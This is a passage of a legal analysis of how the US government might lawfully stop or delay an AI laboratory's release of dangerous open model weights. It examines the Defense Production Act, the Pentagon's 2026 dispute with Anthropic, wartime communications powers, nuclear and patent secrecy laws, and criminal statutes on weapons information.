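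The government could reply that the scarce thing is the head start, since the model is worth most to defenders while attackers do not have it. That is true of the model in the example, but also of most military secrets, which Congress has dealt with in other laws. A judge who accepted the argument would turn a law about shortages into a general power to suppress dangerous technology. The laboratory would cite the major questions doctrine and Mark and Scher's narrower reading of the Act. The foreign laboratory could also end the head start by publishing its own model on Thursday.

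An allocation order would therefore probably fail in court, although the wording is broad enough that officials could issue one without obvious bad faith. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing a formal DPA order would comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. A judge can sometimes grant one within days, so even an order that eventually fails in court might delay the release past Thursday.

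### The threat against Anthropic

The government came close to using these powers against an AI company in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA if the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that Anthropic also risked losing its government contract.

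Rozenshtein's answer depended on what Hegseth wanted. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of supply for an existing product, and the Act's broad language about conditions gave it a respectable case. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the product. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, its case would be weaker because it would be asking for a new product. Retraining would also raise the question of whether the government was forcing the company to express values it rejected.

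Rozenshtein argues that the government's position weakens as its demands move away from priority access to existing products. Hegseth was demanding more access to a model, whereas an order against publication would restrict everyone else's access. Such an order would be even further from priority access than Hegseth's demand, because the government would not be asking the laboratory to supply anything.

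Hegseth never issued the DPA order. When the deadline passed, he used a procurement law instead.

### When the Act expires

Congress has to renew most of the DPA periodically and has sometimes done so late. The Act's main powers lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and agencies lost their authority to rate orders, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress later extended those powers to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

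A draft of the next stopgap funding law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to December 11. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in early September. President Trump used the Act in October to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026), so it was evidently still in force.

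If the Monday in the example were December 7, officials could issue an allocation order before the upload on Thursday, but the Act would expire on Friday unless Congress acted again. If it expired, the laboratory would argue that the order had expired too. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

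### Supply-chain-risk designations

On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which he followed with a formal determination on March 3. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

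One of the two laws Hegseth relied on, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers when it buys national security systems. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the designation political theatre. Hegseth had allowed six months for the transition, a long time to keep using a supplier he considered a threat.

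On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, had denied the company due process, and had broken the law on agency procedure. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted to "make a public example" of the company and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model. She rejected only a claim that Trump had exceeded his own authority. Her order permanently blocks the designation but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk. ABC News reported that the government was likely to fight the ruling. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*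 (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. That court upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. CCIA, a technology trade association that dislikes the ruling, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority did not require hostile intent, and that a supplier can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion and that the majority would let the Pentagon punish a contractor for enforcing its contract. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to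 reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Whichever court is right, a designation only affects what the government and its contractors buy and use. It does not forbid the company to sell to anyone else or to publish its model weights. The Pentagon could bar its contractors from using the American laboratory's model on defence systems, but this would not restrict the attackers whom officials fear.

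The reasoning behind the designation also fits open-weight models poorly. The Pentagon worried that Anthropic might interfere with a system the military depended on, but a developer that has published its weights cannot switch off the Pentagon's copy or technically enforce limits on its use. Officials could still suspect a hidden flaw in the weights, and government lawyers told Lin that models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware. That suspicion might be a reason for the Pentagon not to use the model, but it would not justify keeping it from the public.

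A designation could still frighten a laboratory that sells to the government. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

### Wartime powers over communications

Under section 606 of title 47 of the US Code, which comes from the Communications Act of 1934, a President who proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States can close "any facility or station for wire communication" or let an agency take control of it, with compensation for the owner. A separate power over radio stations also applies in other national emergencies.

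Congress added the power over wires in 1942, with telephones and telegraphs in mind. The government could argue that it now covers the internet, because the Communications Act defines wire communication to include the transmission of writing and signals by cable, along with the equipment and services that support it. The President might then be able to close an American host or disconnect the laboratory's data centre. The first condition might not be hard to meet in 2026. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation partly because of "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

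Section 606 is poorly suited to stopping the release of model weights, however. It lets the President close or control facilities and suspend the rules that apply to them, but it does not let him forbid a particular message. Closing Hugging Face would cut off millions of unrelated files and their users, and a judge would ask why a law about wartime communications justified that for one model. Disconnecting the laboratory would do less damage but would be easier to evade, because even a model the size of Kimi K3 fits on a portable drive, which an employee could take to any office with a fast connection. No President has used the section to close part of the internet, so officials would also be relying on an untested legal claim.

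### Acting without a statute

If no statute fits, the President might claim emergency power under the Constitution. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Truman had seized them because he feared that a steelworkers' strike would cut off weapons for the war in Korea. Justice Hugo Black wrote for a majority of six that neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised the seizure, and that being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to keep production going at home. At the time, the DPA still contained its requisition power, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it.

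Lawyers now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in the Youngstown steel seizure case. He said the President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Where Congress has been silent, he wrote, the result may depend more on events than on abstract theories of law. Under this approach, Truman lost because in 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

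The government would argue that Congress has been silent about model weights and that the danger is urgent. The laboratory would answer that Congress let the requisition power expire and barred the President from using IEEPA to restrict exports of information. Neither decision was about AI, so a judge might well accept that Congress has been silent. But that silence would not be enough for the government to win under Black's opinion, and under Jackson's it would only make a win possible.

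The steel case also shows how long an unlawful order can last. One judge refused to suspend the seizure the day after Truman announced it. Another blocked it on April 29, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold the next day, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled on June 2. Truman's order lasted eight weeks, longer than the three-week pause officials want in the example. Unlike the steel companies, though, a laboratory would not need a court to return its property, because it would still have the file of weights. Congress has set no penalty for disobeying an order that rests on no statute, so the laboratory could upload the weights and argue about the President's powers afterwards.

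### Contracts and funding

The government could persuade a developer to agree to much of what it cannot impose. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced former CIA officer Frank Snepp's promise to submit his writing for review before publication, and awarded the government the profits from a book he had published without that review. A developer that accepted a similar term for its weights would have trouble arguing later that the First Amendment released it from the agreement.

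A standard clause in some Pentagon contracts requires contractors to get written approval before they release unclassified information about the contract, and to request it at least ten business days ahead. If an agency had paid for a model under such a contract, it might be able to refuse approval to release the weights. But the clause has exceptions, including one for fundamental research, and it would not cover a model that the company had trained separately with its own money.

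An agency can also attach conditions, such as a safety test before release, to grants or free time on government computers. The conditions must concern the work the agency is funding. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups fighting AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive federal money, because the rule reached beyond the funded programme. An agency that paid for one small research project could not use that funding to control everything the laboratory publishes.

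These terms have to be in place before the emergency. In the example, the laboratory has signed nothing that limits publication, so officials on Monday could only threaten to withdraw future business or offer something in return for a delay. A threat might not work even against a company with a lot to lose, since Anthropic gave up its Pentagon work rather than drop its two limits. A threat would also expose the government to the retaliation claim that succeeded before Judge Lin. An offer is legally safer, though the laboratory could refuse it. If officials had the money, they could pay the laboratory to wait three weeks while software companies fixed the flaws its model had found, and no court would need to decide whether weights are speech or whether the DPA covers them.

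## Secrecy laws for nuclear data and patents as models for AI

Two older statutes let the government stop people from disclosing information even if they have signed no contract and have never seen a government secret. The Atomic Energy Act applies to anyone who holds information about nuclear weapons, including the person who came up with it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to inventors who seek a patent. Neither would help officials much in stopping the publication of model weights at short notice, but Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research.

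### Information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the development of nuclear weapons from the military to a civilian commission and created a category called Restricted Data. Section 2014(y) of title 42 of the US Code now defines this as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of such material to generate energy. The Department of Energy's official statement of the definition, *Restricted Data*, excludes only information that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

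Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, whoever produces it. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret". On this view, a physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home from published papers could not lawfully show it to a colleague without permission.

Under section 2274, a person who discloses Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. If the person only had reason to believe that the disclosure would have that result, the maximum is ten years. Section 2280 matters more before an upload, because it lets the Attorney General ask a federal court for a restraining order or injunction against anyone about to violate the Act. The government used it in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979)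 to stop a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, which Mark and Scher describe as the only case in which a court directly addressed born secrets.

The Atomic Energy Act would be a powerful tool against a sudden release if it applied, but it covers only nuclear information, and the model in the 72-hour example is dangerous because it can attack software. Unlike IEEPA, the Act does not require a foreign interest in the information, and unlike the EAR, it has no general exclusion for published material. Officials would not have to write a rule or send a letter first, because the disclosure would already be illegal.

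### Whether weights could be Restricted Data

No court has decided whether the weights of an AI model that could design a nuclear weapon would be Restricted Data.

The government's case would be easiest if somebody had trained the model on secret weapons documents. Section 2274 covers documents and other items "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, and the weights would arguably incorporate the documents' contents. The section also lists "model" among those items, although in 1954 Congress was thinking of physical models.

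A laboratory that trained its model only on public material would have a better defence. It could argue that its weights contain a general ability to reason about physics, and that the law does not treat a physicist's brain as a secret document. The government would answer that the born-secret rule has never depended on where the information came from. If the model reliably produces a workable design that the government has not declassified, the design must be in the weights in some form, even if nobody can locate it.

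In deciding whether model weights are Restricted Data, a judge might consider how much work the user has to add. If a short request produces a complete design, the weights are hard to distinguish from an encrypted blueprint. If the model only helps an expert through weeks of calculation, it is closer to a textbook or a computer, and the expert creates the Restricted Data by using it. The word "concerning" in the definition of Restricted Data is broad enough to cover both cases, but read that broadly, the definition would also cover much of an ordinary physics library.

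Proving a violation would also be difficult, because officials might have to reveal something about real weapons to show that the model's design was workable. Mark and Scher note that officials settle many leaks of classified information without prosecuting because of this risk. When they do prosecute, they tend to avoid the Atomic Energy Act. For example, Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008, had passed roughly 150 documents, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, to a contact working for Israel, but prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than a violation of the Act.

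If a court did accept that the weights were Restricted Data, the laboratory's engineers, who have no security clearances, could not lawfully share the file with each other, and a cloud company could not lawfully store it. The same reasoning would apply to any closed model with the same ability, including models that the government uses on ordinary commercial servers. Officials could not simply waive these restrictions, because since 1954 the Act has allowed declassification only where it would pose no "undue risk" to national defence. They would therefore have good reason to ask the laboratory to remove the ability from the model first, and to avoid arguing that the weights are Restricted Data unless the danger was extreme.

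The foreign laboratory's weights might also be Restricted Data under the same reading, since the definition does not depend on where the information originated. In practice, however, an injunction could bind only the laboratory's American host.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

A patent applicant must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it, and the Patent Office eventually publishes that description. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government prevent publication.

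When somebody applies for a patent, Patent Office staff compare the application with a list of sensitive technologies. The current list is classified, but *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes a 1971 version that included chemical warfare agents, solar generators and inflatable boats. If publication might harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents lets defence agencies inspect the application. Section 181 of title 35 of the U.S. Code, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, requires the Commissioner to order the inventor to keep the invention secret if the head of one of these agencies concludes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security". The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but may not know what the agency objected to.

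A secrecy order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times by finding that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a war or a national emergency declared by the President, orders continue without renewal. President Truman's emergency proclamation of December 1950 kept orders in force this way until March 1979, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). A patent application filed in 1936 for a device to encode messages by hand stayed secret until 2000.

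Inventors who disclose an invention despite a secrecy order can lose the patent and any claim to compensation, and a wilful violation carries up to two years in prison. An inventor who obeys can claim compensation, but only after the Patent Office finds the application otherwise ready for a patent. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The House Committee on Government Operations counted only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested, and called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

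The government still uses the Act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly eight times as many as in 2020, and rescinded 40. By the end of fiscal 2025 the total was 6,543, according to a speaker in the video *Your patent sucks*.

Most of these orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. Officials call orders on private inventors "John Doe" orders. No John Doe orders were issued in 2024 and 18 were issued in 2025. Nestor puts the recent average at about 15 a year, out of more than half a million patent applications. The Act therefore mainly keeps the government's own technology out of the patent records, and agencies have little recent practice using it against a private company that objects.

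### The 1978 orders on cryptography

The best-known orders on private inventors concerned encryption, which officials then feared for some of the reasons they now fear AI. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, to patent an encryption device invented by computer science professor George Davida. Six months later, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), Davida received a letter from the Patent Office invoking the Act.

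That same spring the National Security Agency (NSA) considered the phasorphone, a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners had designed for telephones and citizens' band radios. It would have cost about $100, far less than rival devices. Time reported that the inventors had turned down the NSA's offers of research contracts and then consulting work.

Neither of the two NSA directorates that studied the scrambler wanted to classify it, according to a declassified agency history quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, argued that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The director, Admiral Bobby Inman, nevertheless decided to "err on the side of national security" and requested a secrecy order, according to the same history, quoted in Schneier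 on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

Davida and Nicolai both protested, and the government withdrew the two orders before the end of the year, so it never had to defend them in court. Two years later, the House Committee on Government Operations found that no judge had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate or whether the Act was compatible with the First Amendment. Nestor thinks orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional prior restraints, though some threats would be serious enough to justify one. She also says inventors have great difficulty getting the constitutional argument before a judge.

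The episode suggests that an agency will ask for secrecy on thin evidence when asking is easy, and will back down when the inventor protests publicly. An AI laboratory would be much better able to mount a public protest than Davida or Nicolai were.

### Why a laboratory can avoid the Act

The Invention Secrecy Act does not apply to an inventor who never files a patent application. Inman acknowledged in 1979 that if the individual had chosen to publish in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order" (quoted in the congressional report that Nestor cites).

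A laboratory that publishes its model first can still apply for an American patent, because US law gives inventors a year after their own disclosure to do so. A 2013 reform widened the protection for disclosures abroad. The laboratory might lose patent rights in China and parts of Europe, where the rules are stricter, but a company that is giving its model away may not care about those rights.

The Act also fits AI weights poorly because it protects the instructions for making an invention rather than the invention itself. In 1950 a Navy lawyer told Congress that he could hand anyone a barrel of the Navy's secret ship paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, whereas a patent application was "a book which tells the complete story". Weights are more like the paint, because people can run a model without learning how the laboratory trained it. But unlike the paint, weights can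 be copied perfectly, so keeping the training method secret would not stop copies of the model from spreading.

Officials might be able to use a secrecy order if the laboratory had already applied to patent part of the model, such as a new architecture. The order could forbid the laboratory to reveal the architecture, and the weights are useless without it. The application would have to be unpublished, and a defence agency would have to inspect it and decide by Thursday, a process that took six months for Davida's application. A judge might also ask whether the agency was worried about the invention or was using the application to suppress something else. A laboratory that builds on a published architecture, or files no patent application, does not face this risk.

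### What ordinary classification covers

Officials cannot simply classify model weights as Top Secret. Presidents created the ordinary classification system by executive order, mainly to control what the government's own employees and contractors do with its information. The current order, which President Obama issued in 2009, allows an official to classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government.

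President Carter's 1978 order more explicitly barred officials from classifying the product of private research unless the developer had drawn on classified information or the government had acquired a proprietary interest. The House Committee on Government Operations noted that the order expressly left the Invention Secrecy Act untouched.

The weights in the example fail this test because the laboratory trained them with its own money and without government secrets. If officials tested the model, they could classify their own report, but that would not stop the laboratory from uploading the weights. Officials could classify the weights if the government bought them or if the laboratory had trained the model for the Pentagon. An engineer with a security clearance must protect the government's secrets, but the clearance does not make the employer's weights a government secret.

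### Proposals to classify AI research

Mark and Scher accept that no agency can now classify privately produced AI research, and argue that Congress should give one that power. They see this power as a complement to licensing. A licence would control the release of a particular model, but the methods behind it would still spread through papers and conversation, and others could use them to build another model. They compare advanced chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

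Mark and Scher draw on the early history of the atomic bomb, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold sensitive results before the government imposed any secrecy. One unpublished paper from 1940 showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher also point out that nine states are confirmed to have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicised reports of anyone else having them, though they allow that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly. Uranium and plutonium are scarce and difficult to process, so it is hard to tell how much the secrecy laws contributed.

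A serious objection to copying the Atomic Energy Act is that an AI version would cover too much. The Act's definition covers an enormous amount of information, but only about a narrow range of materials and devices. A law that covered all data concerning the design of advanced AI would include university courses, software manuals and much of statistics. A born-secret rule would be especially harsh, because researchers could commit a crime by publishing a result they had no idea was secret. Congress could instead require an official to designate each result as secret first, as with ordinary classification. That would give researchers notice, but the government would lose the speed that makes the nuclear rule attractive in an emergency.

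The same research also has peaceful uses. Nestor gives the example of the fast Fourier transform, a mathematical shortcut that scientists rediscovered while looking for ways to detect nuclear tests. It later transformed signal processing, and classifying it because of its military origin would have greatly harmed civilian engineering. The two uses are even harder to separate in AI, since a method that makes a model better at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and in 1954 it loosened the Atomic Energy Act so that industry could use the research.

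Rosenblum's remark about the open door applies more strongly to AI. Szilard had to persuade a small community of physicists, whereas thousands of people in many countries know how to train language models, and Chinese laboratories publish strong models. Mark and Scher recognise that people can share AI research, and even begin developing AI, on a personal computer. To show how hard it is to enforce secrecy on the internet, they cite Jack Teixeira, who leaked secret assessments of the war in Ukraine to Discord chat rooms in 2023. They answer that monitoring would be even harder without a classification system, which is true but does not show that the system would work.

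The First Amendment is a further obstacle. By their analysis, it is harder to overcome for research than for weights, because it protects academic papers and probably commercial research too. They call an order against publishing a paper a classic prior restraint, which courts allow only to prevent direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 2025 they wrote that AI had not yet demonstrated such harm. Even after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the government would have to connect the danger to a particular paper.

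Several of these objections are weaker against a secrecy law that covers only the unpublished weights of a few very capable models, because keeping the weights secret would not stop anyone from teaching or discussing the methods behind them.

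## Criminal laws on weapons information

Federal law treats nuclear data as secret. It does not treat private information about explosives or germs that way, but it punishes people who pass such information on for criminal ends. Five provisions of the federal criminal code (title 18 of the US Code) might apply to a developer that publishes weights, and all of them depend partly on what the developer knew or intended. A developer that publishes to everyone usually knows that some users will do harm, but not who they are or what they will do.

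| Section | What it forbids | Required state of mind | Maximum prison term | Specific power to seek an injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 842(p) | Distributing information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient intends to | 20 years | No |
| 2339A | Giving property, services, training or other help for listed terrorist crimes | Knowing or intending that the help is for such a crime | 15 years, or life if someone dies | No |
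| 2339B | Giving such help to a designated foreign terrorist organisation | Knowing of the designation or of the group's terrorism | 20 years, or life if someone dies | Yes |
| 175 | Making, acquiring or transferring a biological weapon, or helping a foreign state or an organisation to do so | Knowing conduct, with a weapon as the purpose | Life | Yes, in section 177 |
| 793 | Giving national defence information to people not entitled to receive it | Wilfulness and, for intangible information, reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years | No |

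The model in the 72-hour example attacks software, so sections 842(p) and 175 do not cover it. To test those sections, suppose the model can also guide a novice through making a dangerous biological virus.

### Instructions for making weapons

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, somebody posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes the legislation that followed. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed punishing anyone who distributed information on making explosives if the person "intends or knows" that it will be used for a crime. That wording might have covered a developer that published a model knowing some users would misuse it. Congress instead told the Justice Department to study the problem. In 1997 the Department advised requiring either intent to help a crime or knowledge that "a particular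 recipient" planned one. Congress broadly followed that advice when it passed section 842(p) in 1999.

Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to distribute weapons information to anyone with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of violence. Without that intent, it is a crime only to distribute the information to a person "knowing that such person intends" to use it for violence. Prosecutors could argue that weights are information "pertaining to" weapons if anyone can extract instructions for making a weapon from them. But they would still have to show that the developer intended the weights to be used for violence or knew that a downloader planned to use them that way.

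Convictions are rare. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 842*, a page of federal prosecution data, lists 12 in fiscal 2026 for all of section 842, which mostly covers the explosives trade, such as dealing without a licence. Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in California, received a year in prison in 2003 over a website that offered explosives instructions alongside calls for militant protest. Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist previously convicted of arson, told an audience in San Diego how he had made a firebomb. His jury could not agree on a verdict, and he later pleaded guilty. Jarrett Smith, a soldier, received 30 months in prison in 2020 after giving bomb-making instructions to an undercover FBI agent.

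Austin's case is the closest to open publication, since anyone could read his site. But the site's politics were evidence of his intent, and he pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether that evidence was enough. Prosecutors would have no similar evidence of intent against a laboratory that publishes a general-purpose model with a technical paper and a list of safety tests.

### Incitement and assistance

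In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A laboratory that uploads weights is not advocating anything, so the government would argue that this test does not apply and that the laboratory is supplying criminals with a tool.

Courts have accepted that distinction. In 1993 James Perry murdered three people for money, closely following a manual called *Hit Man*. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin. To get a ruling on the First Amendment alone, Paladin agreed to assume that it had intended to help murderers and had known they would use the book. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect a publisher with that purpose, even if it sold to the public. The court cited an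 earlier case in which the same principle was applied to a computer program for recording and analysing illegal bets. A developer that wanted to help criminals could not defend itself merely by showing that it had released its software to everyone.

Luttig was more cautious about holding publishers liable when they only know of the danger. He wrote that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability for "mere foreseeability or knowledge" of misuse, to protect people who publish to large, mixed audiences. An open-weight developer has such an audience, would not make Paladin's concession, and has not written the harmful instructions itself. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) argues that holding a publisher liable becomes even harder when an AI model produces the text.

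### Material support for terrorism

Section 2339A fits the model in the example better than section 842(p). It covers help in the form of "any property, tangible or intangible", which could include weights, and its list of crimes includes some serious attacks on computers as well as biological and chemical weapons offences. It also does not expressly require the supplier to know who will commit the crime. Prosecutors could argue that if a million people will download a model that writes working attacks, the developer is practically certain that at least one of them will commit a listed crime, and that practical certainty counts as knowledge.

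The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, which knew that the group recruited on their platforms. The Court held unanimously that the companies had not aided and abetted the attack, because that requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (quoted in *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for AI companies). The platforms had treated the group like any other user and had no particular connection to the attack. Knowing that some customers are criminals is not enough, since that would also make telephone companies accomplices to crimes their customers commit.

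The Court left prosecutors one possible argument when it said that a supplier might be liable for selling a terrorist group especially dangerous goods. It cited a 1943 case about a company that sold morphine to a doctor in quantities no legitimate medical practice could need. The government would argue that a model able to hack hospitals and power stations is more like morphine than like a telephone line. Unlike the morphine company, however, a laboratory that publishes weights for anyone to download does not know who its customers are.

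Section 2339B requires the defendant to know about the recipient of the support, but not about a particular crime it will further. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American groups wanted to teach Kurdish and Tamil organisations, which the government had designated as terrorist, to use international law and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government could forbid this even though the groups wanted only peace. Knowing of the organisations' connection to terrorism was enough, without any intent to further it.

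In that ruling, the Court also explained that the law covers support that people give to a designated group, or in coordination with it, but not independent advocacy. The ruling may still seem threatening to a developer because a designated group could easily download its model, but a public upload involves no coordination with anybody. The developer's position would change if its staff answered a known member's technical questions or sent the group a copy.

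### Biological weapons and defence secrets

Publishing weights does not amount to making or transferring a biological weapon under Section 175, because weights are not a germ, a toxin or a device for spreading one. The government would have to rely on the section's wording about helping a foreign state or an organisation, and prove that the laboratory knew it was giving that help.

Under section 793, part of the Espionage Act of 1917, the required state of mind is the easiest to prove. A laboratory whose own tests show that its model can break into computers has reason to believe that the weights could help a foreign government. It is harder to show that the weights are national defence information, as the law requires. The Supreme Court has read that term broadly, but courts have generally limited it to information that the government keeps secret. In 1945 an appeals court overturned the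 conviction of a man who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany, because he had used only public sources. The laboratory's weights are not public before release, but the government has never held them. The law also covers only disclosure to people "not entitled to receive" the information, and no rule determines who is entitled to receive a private company's weights.

### Evidence that could change the result

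Two prosecutions compared by Just Security show that prosecutors need evidence of active help with a crime as well as knowledge of it. In 2014 the Justice Department charged FedEx with helping illegal online pharmacies by shipping their drugs, although FedEx treated them like its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial in 2016. The managers of Backpage, a site full of prostitution advertisements, edited the advertisements to hide what was on offer and coached customers on evading the site's own rules. Some were convicted by juries and others pleaded guilty.

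For an open-weight developer, comparable evidence might be internal messages about attracting criminal users, a version advertised to extremists, or staff who helped strangers get weapons recipes out of the model. Without such evidence, the Justice Department might not bring a case. In August 2025 the acting head of its criminal division, Matthew Galeotti, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that someone who contributes to an open-source project without intending to assist crime is not criminally liable. A defence lawyer would certainly quote him, although he was speaking about cryptocurrency and the Department can change its policy.

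*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a developer can also cite its safety features as evidence that it never intended the crimes of users who got round them. This is less convincing for open weights, because the developer knows that users can remove the safeguards. Even so, the person who removes them may be the one held liable. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) concluded that, under the European Union's draft AI Act, whoever altered and released a model would be liable if a terrorist used it to cause a pandemic, and the original developer probably would not.

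State prosecutors can sometimes rely on recklessness, a lower standard than intent. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that a dog owner could be guilty of murder if she knew that her conduct endangered life. She had ignored repeated warnings and about thirty incidents before her dogs killed a neighbour. But a homicide charge requires a death, so prosecutors could use one to punish a release only long after the weights had spread.

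### The effect of a written warning

On Monday evening, officials could write to the American laboratory, describe the danger and tell it not to publish. If the export rules required a licence, ignoring the letter could help prove a wilful violation. Under the weapons laws, a general warning would add little, because the laboratory already knows from its own tests what the model can do. The letter would make it hard for the laboratory to plead ignorance, but it would not show that the laboratory wanted anyone to commit a crime.

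FedEx had received repeated warnings from drug regulators and Congress that the pharmacies' practices were illegal. The judge wanted to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who dealt with the company regularly but had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies. A letter plainly telling the laboratory not to publish would provide the instruction that those agents never gave, but evidence of intent would still be lacking.

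The Supreme Court gave even less weight to warnings in *Cox v. Sony*, decided on March 25, 2026. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about customers who were copying music illegally. The Court held that a company is not liable "for merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will use it to infringe copyright, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026). To be liable, the company must have encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. This civil copyright ruling does not bind a court applying a terrorism law, but a judge would be unlikely to make it easier to imprison a supplier than to collect damages from one.

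A specific warning would be much more powerful. If the letter identified a group, described the attack it was planning and said that it intended to download the weights on Thursday, the laboratory would know that a particular recipient intended a particular violent crime. Section 842(p) requires such knowledge, which was missing in *Taamneh*. If the laboratory published the weights, it could not stop the group from downloading them. Its best defence would be Luttig's suggestion that the First Amendment protects people who publish to the public with knowledge of a crime but no intent to assist it, but the Supreme Court has never settled that point. Officials may rarely have such intelligence by Monday, or be willing to reveal it. If they threatened prosecution without a plausible charge, the laboratory could claim coercion under *Vullo*.

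### Threats of prosecution and injunctions

A threat of prosecution might still delay the release. The laboratory's directors would risk prison for a model they plan to give away, and their lawyers would probably advise them to wait. The threat would have little effect on staff of the foreign laboratory who never travel to the United States.

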